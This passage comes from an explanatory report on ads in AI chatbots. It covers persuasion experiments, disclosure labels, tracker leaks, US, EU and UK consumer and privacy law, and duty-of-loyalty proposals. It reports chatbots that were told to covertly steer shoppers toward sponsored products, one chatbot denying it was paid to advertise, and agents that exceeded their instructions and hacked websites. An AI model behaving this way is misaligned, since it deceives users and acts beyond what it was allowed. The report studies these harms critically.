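The chatbot advertised whenever a product was remotely relevant, nearly eight times per conversation on average. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a commercial chatbot that advertised less often might annoy people less, and its advertising might be harder to notice.

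### Persuasion in a bookshop

Tang and colleagues mostly measured opinions, whereas Salvi and colleagues measured what people chose, in the bookshop experiment that also looked at tailored pitches. In January and February 2026, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each picked a title from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly made one in five displayed books "sponsored", so people who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

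| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

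Replacing the search page with a chatbot had little effect on sales of sponsored books unless the researchers told the chatbot to persuade users. All five models were about equally persuasive. When told to hide their intent, they toned down their pitches and so sold fewer sponsored books, but still far more than the search page did.

The accuracy score is zero for anyone who noticed no bias, which was most people. When the chatbot persuaded openly but without labels, only 22.3% of shoppers reported any bias. Those shoppers identified the promoted books with 80% accuracy, so the main difficulty was suspecting bias at all.

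The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may help somewhat. But more than half of the shoppers still chose a sponsored book after a warning that the chatbot would promote some titles. Oddly, accuracy reached only 35.1% when the promoted books carried labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion did not count as bias, in which case the figure understates how many saw the labels.

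The experiment shows more clearly that the chatbots steered shoppers than that they harmed them. Afterwards, each shopper could swap the chosen book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction. But about two thirds of the shoppers preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked. They had little at stake and little reason to resist a pitch, so people choosing a loan might be more careful. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and by 1 point among those who had used the search page.

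### Ads that read well and ads that people see

A company can also leave an answer unchanged and choose only where to put the ad. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) inserted the same short ad into 258 conversations, placing it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared two versions at a time and judged, among other things, which ad was easier to notice, which they would be more likely to click and which version they preferred overall. They made 18,576 judgments in all, some with a "Sponsored" marker on the ads and some without.

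The researchers turned these judgments into a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so 0.25 would mean no preference. Leaving aside ties and the order of display, position A beats position B with probability

v_A / (v_A + v_B),

where v is the score. An unlabelled ad late in the answer scores 0.352 for overall preference and one before the answer scores 0.132, so readers would prefer the late ad about 73% of the time.

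| Position of the ad | Preferred overall: unlabelled / labelled | Easier to notice: unlabelled / labelled | More likely to click: unlabelled / labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 / 0.176 | 0.802 / 0.605 | 0.288 / 0.304 |
| Early in the answer | 0.234 / 0.209 | 0.046 / 0.200 | 0.188 / 0.174 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 / 0.252 | 0.017 / 0.105 | 0.199 / 0.153 |
| After the answer | 0.281 / 0.364 | 0.136 / 0.091 | 0.325 / 0.369 |

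When the ad had no label, readers liked it most where it was hardest to notice. When they had a clear view of both which version they preferred and which ad was more noticeable, they preferred the version with the more noticeable ad only 30% of the time without labels and 33% with them. A company that tuned unlabelled ads for user satisfaction would therefore tend to put them where people overlook them.

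Labels made ads inside the answer easier to spot. When ads were labelled, readers preferred them at the end and said they would be most likely to click them there. A company that labels its ads therefore has good commercial reasons to put them after the answer, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. Of the four labelled positions, ads at the end were the hardest to notice, but ChatGPT shows a separate card with an image, which probably stands out more than the lines of text in this study.

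The readers knew they were comparing ads, so the scores do not measure how many people would spot one in ordinary use. The readers also only predicted whether they would click. Most importantly for the conflict of interest, Ai and colleagues kept the rest of each answer the same, so they did not test what happens when the answer itself favours the advertiser.

### What a label leaves out

Suppose the assistant offers the woman with the overdue rent three loans and correctly labels one of them "Sponsored". She can't learn from the label that the assistant warned about fees only for the other two, that it treated her problem as a temporary shortage of cash, or that it should have included a payment plan with her landlord. She might even trust the rest of the answer more because the advertising seems confined to one line.

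The bookshop chatbots worked in a similar way. They praised nearly all the sponsored books, but the strongest predictors of a user choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. Sponsored books got 67 more words on average. The models chose these techniques during each conversation, so the techniques may not have caused the sales. Sponsorship labels did not change how the models sold, except that the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

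Research on native advertising, which imitates the articles or posts around it, helps explain when disclosure works. People resist persuasion more when they recognise the tactic, and a 2017 study of sponsored Facebook posts suggests that disclosure matters most when it reveals an intention they had not already noticed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) draw on this work in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which reports a test with 1,500 British adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy and had been told to persuade with facts and hide its aim.

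Without a notice, the conversation with the chatbot moved support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent "AI-generated" label, the shift was practically the same, at 13.1 points, probably because nearly everybody already knew they were talking to an AI. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim.

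This disclosure worked much better than the one in the bookshop. It described the chatbot's method as well as its goal, which may explain the difference, although people may also defend their political views more strongly than their choice of a novel. A similar notice for the woman would tell her that the assistant has instructions to recommend one lender and play down the alternatives. Companies have little reason to volunteer such a notice. In the British experiment, the full notice also made people judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and support harsher penalties for it. Such notices also rely on the company to describe its methods honestly, and people may ignore them after seeing them many times.

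Even a warning that describes a chatbot's bias may not help users resist it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a flattering chatbot with 2,610 people. Labels that mentioned the flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less but did not reduce its influence.

*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) proposes labelling a whole answer when its framing or the sources it relies on reflect a commercial connection. Clear signals, such as affiliate links (which earn the publisher a commission), would trigger the label. It would appear on an answer built on paid reviews, but not on one that leaves out the landlord, because an omission contains no link. The paper also warns that too many labels can backfire, and recommends testing them on users first.

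### What users can do

Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, advise people to look for words such as "sponsored", be more suspicious of little-known brands, and watch for sudden changes of tone. The advice about brands would not have helped in their experiment, where people overlooked ads for LinkedIn and Coursera because the names were familiar. Changes of tone are also a weaker clue with better models. One participant thought GPT-3.5 seemed like a salesperson, while GPT-4o's ads blended in more.

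Users can also ask the chatbot about its ads, as about 18 participants in Tang and colleagues' study did, many more than clicked on the label. GPT-4o tended to drop the ads when users objected, but GPT-3.5 struggled to do so. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Asking a chatbot to leave out a product may therefore work, but its denial is poor evidence that no seller has paid.

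Switching off personalised ads in ChatGPT may change which ads the woman sees, but it would not correct an answer that was already biased. Meta, however, has prevented users of Meta AI from opting out of targeted ads, according to Johnson (2026), who runs a polling company.

A temporary chat would have kept the woman's debts out of memory, but only if she had chosen one before mentioning them. She would also have to explain her circumstances again each time, which is more inconvenient the more useful she finds memory.

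A better defence against the bookshop chatbots' methods may be to ask for a neutral comparison table, which almost eliminated sponsored choices in the flight test. If the assistant must give the same details for every option, it has less room to describe one at length and dismiss the others. But it can still choose which options to include. The flight test also involved no real shoppers and measured only what models recommended.

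Paying for an ad-free plan protects her only in ChatGPT itself and does nothing about a shop's or travel site's own chatbot.

### What people accept for a free assistant

Most AI users say they would accept ads in free tools. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports a February 2026 poll of 409 adults in the United States, Canada and Britain who used AI tools to answer questions. Of these, 83% said they would keep using free versions with ads and 6% said they would switch to a paid one. The sample was not weighted to match the population. In Britain, YouGov found that 66% of generative AI users were open to ads if the tools stayed free, while 21% would rather pay to avoid them.

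Other surveys seem to contradict this. Ipsos polled 1,085 US adults in late January 2026, just before ads came to ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal reports that 63% agreed ads would make them trust AI search results less, and 24% disagreed. In a Harris Poll published in Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026), 72% of US adults were at least somewhat concerned about chatbots using their conversations to target ads. Adblock Plus makes ad-blocking software, so it benefits from such concern. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* surveyed 48 people about ads inside the answers themselves, and only 4.2% found them acceptable.

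These results are compatible, because people can dislike ads and still prefer them to paying a monthly fee. Agreeing to see ads in return for free access is different from agreeing to worse advice. Someone who tells a pollster that ads are fine may be picturing a labelled box that is easy to ignore.

People's survey answers also differ from their reactions to ads they do not recognise. Many expect to trust an assistant less if it carries ads, yet participants in Tang and colleagues' study gave their highest ratings to a chatbot with unlabelled ads. A company that labels its ads clearly may therefore lose more trust than one that hides them, at least until somebody exposes the hidden ads.

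The defences are hardest to use for people who are short of money. *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*, a study by the market research company Zappi, found that 22% of its participants, who were mostly frequent users, had their own premium subscription and another 9% had one through work or school. The share among all users is probably much lower, judging by ChatGPT's subscriber numbers. The audit of ChatGPT's ads also found that accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to be shown one.

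Defences that cost no money still take time and knowledge, and users under urgent financial pressure may lack both. Researchers have not established which users are worst at noticing paid influence. Nearly all of Tang and colleagues' participants had used ChatGPT before, and many still missed the ads. Newcomers might miss more of them, or they might be more suspicious. Salvi and colleagues want future experiments to test whether knowledge of AI helps, and whether people resist better when more money is at stake.

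## What consumer protection and privacy law requires

Most users cannot spot paid influence, so they depend on what the law requires of the company. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules with shops, newspapers and search engines in mind, and regulators have only begun to apply them to assistants.

Three invented cases test how far those rules apply. The woman with the overdue rent asks which loan to take, and her assistant recommends a lender that pays it a commission, with no label. A man tells his assistant in May that he has type 2 diabetes. In November he asks what to pack for a hiking trip, and below the answer is a clearly labelled ad for a glucose monitor, which the ad system picked because of his illness. A third user asks for a good kettle. The assistant's maker also runs an online shop, and the assistant recommends the shop's own brand over a better kettle, although no outside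 seller has paid.

### An unlabelled loan recommendation

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. The woman reasonably takes the recommendation as a judgement about her needs and would want to know about the commission before signing, so failing to disclose it very probably counts as deceptive.

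Under the FTC's 2015 policy statement on ads that resemble the content around them, an ad can deceive people about its source even if everything it claims about the product is true. A label prevents this only if people notice and understand it. The small "Sponsored" link that about half the participants in Tang and colleagues' study overlooked might not be enough.

The closest precedent, which also concerns loans, is the FTC's case against LendEDU, a US website that ranked student loans, personal loans and credit cards and called its information objective and unbiased. In February 2020 the FTC alleged that lenders could buy higher rankings and ratings, and that LendEDU's staff and their friends and families had supplied most of its favourable reviews on another site. LendEDU settled for $350,000, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC could have made much the same complaint if LendEDU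 had delivered its rankings through a chatbot.

OpenAI's promise that advertisers will not influence ChatGPT's answers would make such a case easier to bring. The FTC presumes that an express claim is material, so it could rely on the promise if advertisers did influence the answers. If a company had made no such promise, the FTC would have to prove that users took the assistant's answers to be impartial. The law therefore gives a cautious company some reason to promise less.

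A case would also be harder if nobody had agreed to sell a ranking and the bias came from the company choosing the model version that earned the most. There would be no payment for placement to disclose, and perhaps no employee who knew about the bias.

Section 5's ban on unfair practices depends less on what the company told users. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The ban could cover steering that works despite a label. But the company would count free access to the assistant as a benefit, and the FTC would need evidence of what the woman would have done with an unbiased answer.

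US financial law comes closer to a rule about conflicts of interest. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also bans "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in her interests. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that comparison sites could break this rule by steering people to loans for the sites' own gain. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025 along with dozens of other documents, but the statute still applies. To use the statute against the maker of an AI assistant, the Bureau would first have to show that the maker provides a financial service.

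The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair whatever their effect. Since 2022 the list has included answering a consumer's search query without clearly disclosing paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. The preamble to the amending law counts a higher commission per sale as such a payment if it buys a better position. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology presents them, so a company has little room to argue that one loan named in a conversation is exempt because it is not a set of search results. The directive also prohibits hiding the commercial intent of a practice when this is likely to affect a consumer's decision.

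An assistant's memory gives a European regulator a further argument. When judging whether a company has put undue pressure on a consumer, the regulator must consider whether the company exploited a misfortune it knew about that was serious enough to impair her judgement. A shop seldom knows that a customer may lose her home, but an assistant's maker may have a record of it. The regulator would still have to persuade a court that a database entry makes the company "aware" of her situation.

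The EU's AI Act contains a narrower ban, which took effect in February 2025. It covers AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. In both cases, the ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines give an example close to the loan: a system that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in severe financial difficulty.

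A recommendation that costs the woman $10 would not cause enough harm to violate the Act. Steering thousands of people who are behind on their rent into payday loans might. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble exempts ordinary advertising that complies with other laws, so a regulator would probably start with consumer law anyway.

The United Kingdom replaced its rules on unfair commercial practices with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, but hiding commercial intent can still be a misleading omission. The larger change is that, since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide without going to court that a company has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Act also recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, as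 well as their age, health or credulity. A company that recommends loans to people in arrears therefore has to consider how its practice affects someone in that position.

### US action on chatbot ads in 2025 and 2026

The United States has so far seen more inquiries and proposals than enforcement actions. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It also asked how the companies make money from engagement and what they do with information from conversations.

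Senator Edward Markey wrote to the heads of seven technology companies on January 22, 2026, six days after OpenAI announced its ad test. He asked how they would protect users from manipulation if they put ads in chatbots (Office of Senator Edward Markey, *Urges transparency from OpenAI on its announcement*, 2026). In his letter to OpenAI, he argued that ads in an active, personalised conversation differ from ads that people see while browsing (Markey, 2026).

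The FTC's most relevant action was aimed at state AI laws rather than advertising. A December 2025 executive order had told the agency to address state laws that make AI companies alter truthful outputs. In July 2026 the FTC responded with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which warned that steering an AI system against consumers' reasonable expectations may deceive them. The FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's AI law in its announcement. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) summarises the argument that, because companies have marketed their products as giving the best answer they can, quietly steering users away from a correct answer can be deception.

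If trying to comply with a state law does not excuse hidden steering, a lender's commission should not excuse it either. But the proposal would still allow steering that companies properly disclose. According to another law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), companies can change what users expect by disclosing, repeatedly and conspicuously, that their systems put other goals first. A company could then openly sell influence over its answers, and experiments on labels suggest that many users would follow the advice anyway.

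The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, opposes the proposal. It argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment's protection of speech by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that it exceeds the agency's powers under Section 5 (EFF, 2026). The speech objection is weaker when the FTC acts against hidden commissions. The agency would only have to show that a lender had paid for the recommendation, without deciding which loan was best, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

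On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. The Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) discusses agents that went beyond their instructions and hacked websites, but does not mention advertising.

The AI Advertising Disclosure Act, a bill Representative Seth Magaziner introduced in Congress on August 25, 2026, directly addresses the loan case. It would require chatbots and AI search engines to disclose when paid commercial arrangements influence their responses, according to his office's *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026). The bill would change little for the glucose monitor ad, which already has a label, or the kettle recommendation, which nobody paid for.

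State legislatures have been more active, but mostly on problems other than hidden advertising. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* identifies three main areas of regulation: disclosure requirements, companion chatbots, and chatbots that provide professional services. Oregon's new law, for example, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. From January 2027, it will let users sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). A right to fixed damages would also be useful against hidden advertising, because a user seldom loses enough money from one slanted answer to justify suing over the loss alone.

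### An ad chosen from a remembered illness

The company discloses who paid for the glucose monitor ad, so the legal question is whether it may use information about the man's diabetes to choose that ad.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, insurers and firms that work for them, so it does not usually apply to a consumer chatbot. The FTC has acted against companies that passed health information to advertisers after promising to keep it private. BetterHelp, an online therapy service, agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million over such allegations. But the maker of the man's assistant has not passed his information to advertisers. If it clearly told users that it uses memories for advertising, the FTC would have trouble calling the practice deceptive.

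State law may protect a user with diabetes who asks an assistant for a packing list and is shown an ad for a glucose monitor. About twenty states have general privacy laws, and most require consent before a company uses data that reveals a diagnosis. Washington's My Health My Data Act also covers inferences about health from other information, and lets people sue. Maryland goes further and allows companies to use sensitive data only when strictly necessary for something the consumer requested, and the ad is not necessary to provide a packing list.

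Most of these state laws let him refuse targeted advertising, but many define it as ads based on a person's activity across unrelated companies' sites and apps. That definition doesn't cover an ad that an assistant selects from its own memory, although the memory may reveal more about him than his browsing history.

Utah has the rule that best fits this conflict of interest, but it covers only mental health chatbots. The statute (Utah Legislature, 2025) lets such a chatbot advertise a product in a conversation only if it clearly identifies the ad and any sponsorship behind it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), the company also may not use what the user writes to decide whether to show an ad. The second requirement separates the conversation from the advertising even if the user never notices a label or changes a setting. ChatGPT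 is a general assistant, so the statute probably doesn't cover it, even though people discuss their mental health with it.

The European Union's GDPR prohibits companies from processing health data unless an exception applies, and the only one likely to fit advertising is explicit consent to that particular use. The man agreed, at most, to let the assistant remember his diabetes so that it could give better answers. A setting switched on by default would not count as consent either, because consent requires a clear action by the user. The GDPR's purpose limitation principle also bars the company from reusing the information in ways incompatible with its reason for collecting it.

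These rules would still apply if the company stored only indirect clues to sensitive information. In 2022 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that data which indirectly reveals something sensitive receives the same protection. A memory that mentions metformin, a common diabetes drug, would therefore probably count as health data.

The court applied this strict approach to advertising in two cases about Meta. The first, decided in July 2023, concerned Facebook's practice of combining data from its own service with data about its users from other websites and apps. Meta had argued that personalised ads were part of its contract with users or served its legitimate interests. The court held that the contract could justify only what was objectively indispensable to the service, and that, without users' consent, Meta's interest in funding itself through ads did not override their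 rights. Users must be free to refuse, and a company may have to offer those who do an equivalent service without this use of data, for an appropriate fee if necessary.

The 2023 ruling also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary information together and cannot separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A memory summary that lists diabetes between hiking and cooking looks like such a mixture. A company would need either explicit consent to use the whole summary for ads or a reliable way to remove the mention of diabetes first.

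In October 2024 the court decided a case brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who had received ads aimed at gay people. It ruled that Meta could not use all the personal data it held for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type of data. It also held that Schrems's mention of his sexuality at a public event did not allow Meta to use other data about it for ads. The court set no maximum number of months, so the six months between the man's disclosure and the ad are not automatically too long. But the limit follows from the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which applies even where users consent, so a company could not avoid it by asking permission to use a lifetime of chats for advertising.

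The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data, even with consent, and from showing minors any ads based on profiling. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. A chat with an assistant is private, so the bans probably don't cover an ad shown below it. But Instagram is clearly an online platform, so the ban on using sensitive data would apply if Meta chose an ad there based on what a user told its assistant about their health.

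ChatGPT's web search may instead count as a search engine. In 2025, OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the 45 million at which the Commission can impose the DSA's heaviest duties. These include assessing risks to users, commissioning independent audits and publishing a database of ads. But the ban on sensitive profiling is a rule for platforms, so it would not automatically apply to a search engine. The GDPR is therefore the man's main protection in Europe, which may help explain why OpenAI initially excluded the European Economic Area from personalised ads.

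The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main rules when it left the EU, including the rule on explicit consent for health data. People there can also object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. In 2025 the UK's data protection regulator said this right covers targeted online ads, in a case the campaigner Tanya O'Carroll had brought against Meta. Meta settled and agreed to stop using her data for such ads.

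A labelled ad can also exploit weaknesses that the law does not class as sensitive. Debt is not among the GDPR's special categories, so the woman has less protection against a loan ad timed for the day before her rent is due than against an ad based on diabetes. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that could cover unfair personalisation of this kind, along with manipulative design. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so in December 2026 the Act does not bind any company.

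### An assistant that prefers its own shop

Rules on sponsorship mostly don't cover the kettle recommendation, because no outside seller paid for it. A company may usually promote its own goods, and customers in a shop expect it to. The legal difficulty arises when the assistant implies that it has compared the whole market.

An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 bars a business from misrepresenting that a site or organisation it controls gives independent opinions about a category of products that includes its own. The FTC had in mind review sites secretly run by sellers, but the wording could cover an assistant that claims to recommend the best kettles from any seller when the company behind it owns a shop that sells them. The FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. The company could probably comply by stating clearly that it owns the shop, even if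 the assistant still recommended the shop's kettle over a better one.

In the EU, online marketplaces must tell consumers the main factors that determine how they rank products. The same duty may apply to an assistant that lets people search for goods from different sellers. It would require the company to tell users if the shop's profit is a main factor, but not to rank products fairly.

Only competition law directly prohibits companies from favouring their own products, and it does so only for the largest companies. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars designated "gatekeepers" from favouring their own products in rankings on their designated services. The Commission can designate virtual assistants, but its first list, in September 2023, included none. The list did include Google's search engine, so a biased AI answer within Google Search would be much easier to challenge than the same answer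 in a separate app. Self-preference can also be an abuse of dominance under older law, and in 2024 the Court of Justice upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for favouring its own shopping comparison service.

The UK drew a similar boundary in October 2025, when the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search. This status lets the CMA set rules for Google, such as requiring it to rank results fairly. It covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant.

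These laws give a small company much more freedom to favour its own shop than they give a dominant company. That makes sense if the aim is to protect rival sellers, who can reach customers elsewhere when the company is small, but it does little for the buyer of the kettle. A regulator would also have to show that the answer favoured the shop because of who owned it. The FTC faces the same difficulty in its case over Amazon's search results.

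### Conversations that reach trackers

OpenAI's promise to keep conversations from advertisers does not cover everything that can leave a chat. Web pages routinely load other companies' trackers, and a chatbot's page can expose a link to the conversation or a title that summarises it. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, looked for such leaks in the IMDEA study of nine chatbots. According to Rijo, the researchers worked in Spain in May 2026 and posed as users with a medical condition. They varied the cookie choice and account type, and recorded which outside services each chatbot contacted.

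All nine websites contacted at least one advertising or tracking service, and together they sent traffic to 44 outside organisations. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, reports that five of the websites sent conversation links to trackers and three sent titles to outside companies. The sites sent some of this data with advertising cookies or hashed email addresses, which can connect a chat with an existing advertising profile. The researchers found no consistent difference between free and paid accounts.

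Grok made conversations readable by default to anyone with the link, and passed their links and titles to Meta and TikTok. ChatGPT sent a conversation identifier to Datadog, a software monitoring company. An assistant without ads can still be connected to the advertising industry. Anthropic shows no ads in Claude, but if users accepted all cookies, it forwarded events to eleven outside services, including Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, probably to measure its own advertising. According to IMDEA's project page, LeakyLM, Anthropic's settings blocked conversation titles from this data, and the forwarding stopped if users rejected non-essential cookies.

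IMDEA found no evidence that a tracker had read anybody's conversation. The blogger ndurner argued in *LeakyLM*, a post about the May findings, that the researchers had overdramatized them. A leaked link gave access to the content only with Grok and some Perplexity settings, since links to private ChatGPT or Claude conversations don't open for outsiders. This correction about access is fair, but a tracker that received a revealing title with a hashed email address could learn about the user without opening the chat.

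The leaks may often be accidental. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a separate study of chatbot websites, found that many arose because chatbots put a summary of the conversation in the page's title, which trackers collect automatically. It also found that some chatbots leaked users' exact prompts and many leaked email addresses. Even an accidental leak can break the law. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a site stores or reads information on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for the service. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) questions whether the companies have a clear legal basis under the GDPR for sharing the data, and whether they tell users enough about it.

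The researchers reported their findings to data protection authorities in the EU and the UK on April 13, 2026. Spain's authority, the AEPD, cited the work in May and asked to discuss it at a June meeting of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. The study does not record what came of the request. In late September, del Castillo reported in *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* (2026) that European authorities were analysing the findings. In October, the AEPD advised the public to review what AI agents have in their memory and history, and not to give them permanent permissions (Europa Press, *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA*, 2026).

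A private lawsuit may have worked faster. On March 31, 2026, a user filed a US class action against Perplexity, Meta and Google. Perplexity stopped sending conversation links to Meta on April 3, and LeakyLM suggests the lawsuit was a likely reason. By contrast, the researchers notified xAI about Grok in April, received no reply, and found its conversation links still public on September 10.

### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

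Under most of these laws, a company can defend itself by showing that it disclosed the conflict or that the user agreed. A duty of loyalty would require the company to put the user's interests ahead of its own, regardless of what she had accepted in the terms of service.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2016 that companies such as Facebook and Google become "information fiduciaries". These companies know a lot about their users, who know little about them and have to trust them, much as patients trust doctors. Balkin argued that the companies should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though less extensive than a doctor's. They could still sell ads, but could not win people's trust and then use their information against them. The proposal also offered an answer to First Amendment objections, since US law already restricts how doctors and lawyers may use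 what their clients tell them. Senator Brian Schatz turned similar ideas into the Data Care Act, first introduced in 2018, but Congress has not passed it.

By this standard, choosing the loan for its commission would be a breach, because the company would be using what it knew about the woman's debts against her. The ad for the glucose monitor is a less clear case. If the device is useful and fairly priced, Balkin's version might permit the ad, whereas the GDPR would forbid it without explicit consent, so a duty of loyalty is not always stricter than privacy law.

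Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen published the best-known objection to a duty of loyalty to users in 2019. They pointed out that the directors of companies such as Facebook already owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If manipulative ads are profitable, a duty to users would conflict with that loyalty. A doctor's interests can also conflict with a patient's, but a doctor does not normally owe investors a legal duty to earn as much as possible from each patient. Khan and Pozen doubted that a company could be loyal to users while its whole business depended on exploiting their data.

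Balkin replied that shareholders are entitled only to profits a company can make lawfully. If the law required loyalty to users, directors would have to comply, as they do with pollution limits. This answers the legal part of the objection, but directors under pressure from investors would still be tempted to interpret the duty as narrowly as they could. The duty is vague because a court would have to judge whether an answer about loans was disloyal, whereas pollution can be measured.

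OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The legal conflict Khan and Pozen describe is therefore weaker for these two companies than for Meta or Google. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so the woman could not use it to challenge her loan recommendation.

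Two papers from 2026 adapt the duty to assistants. *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, by Jacob Erickson, relies mainly on disclosure. An assistant on a platform funded by payday lenders would have to reveal that funding if a user asked about small-business loans. Assistants would also have to disclose conflicts arising from ownership, so Grok might warn users that it is unlikely to be neutral about Elon Musk. The disclosure rule would also cover the kettle. Erickson's test is whether a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised. If the conflict were harmful enough, the assistant could decline to answer and explain why.

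Erickson also replies to likely objections, arguing that the company that makes a tool can owe loyalty even though the tool itself cannot. Technology companies could meet such a duty, as law firms and medical practices already do. A loyal assistant would not have to be overbearing, since it could still tell an adult about vaping while explaining the risks. These replies address whether the duty is workable more than whether a company would follow it at the expense of its revenue. Erickson expects loyalty to build trust over time, but users would first have to be able to tell a loyal assistant from a disloyal one.

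Lange puts less weight on disclosure and more on how the company is organised. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it cannot, it must keep the conflict from influencing its judgement, and if that fails too, it must stop the activity. In the case of the woman's loan, the company could refuse commissions from lenders. Failing that, it could keep the people who earn money from lenders away from those who train and test the assistant, and have independent reviewers check their decisions. If commissions still influenced the answers, the assistant would have to stop recommending loans.

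Lange considers neutralising conflicts of interest harder for assistants than for human advisers. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, at least in principle, whereas a company may train its model on the same measure that brings in revenue. Separating teams does not help if the training signal still connects them. Lange therefore holds that training on evidence that users benefited creates no conflict, while training on retention or revenue is a conflict in itself. User satisfaction is an imperfect substitute for evidence of benefit, and relying on it becomes disloyal if the company knows the measure is misleading and leaves it uncorrected to protect engagement.

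To meet the older objections, Lange limits the duty to assistants that people use over time and rely on, rather than applying it to digital platforms in general. Khan and Pozen had also feared that a fiduciary label would make companies look trustworthy and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as restricting their business models. Lange presents the duty as a supplement to regulation and competition policy. That answers the worry in theory, but legislators who had just passed a loyalty law might well feel they had done enough.

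A specific prohibition would be easier to enforce in some cases. Utah's rule on mental health chatbots depends only on whether the company used the conversation to choose an ad, not on whether the ad was loyal. If a similar rule covered general assistants and their memories, the man would not see an ad based on his diabetes, and nobody would have to decide what was in his best interests. The rule would not necessarily prevent a slanted loan recommendation to the woman, because a company can slant an answer without using anything it remembers about her.

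## How memory can be kept apart from advertising, and how to check

A company can keep an assistant's memories of its users out of advertising without stopping advertisers from influencing the assistant's answers, and vice versa, so it has to promise both.

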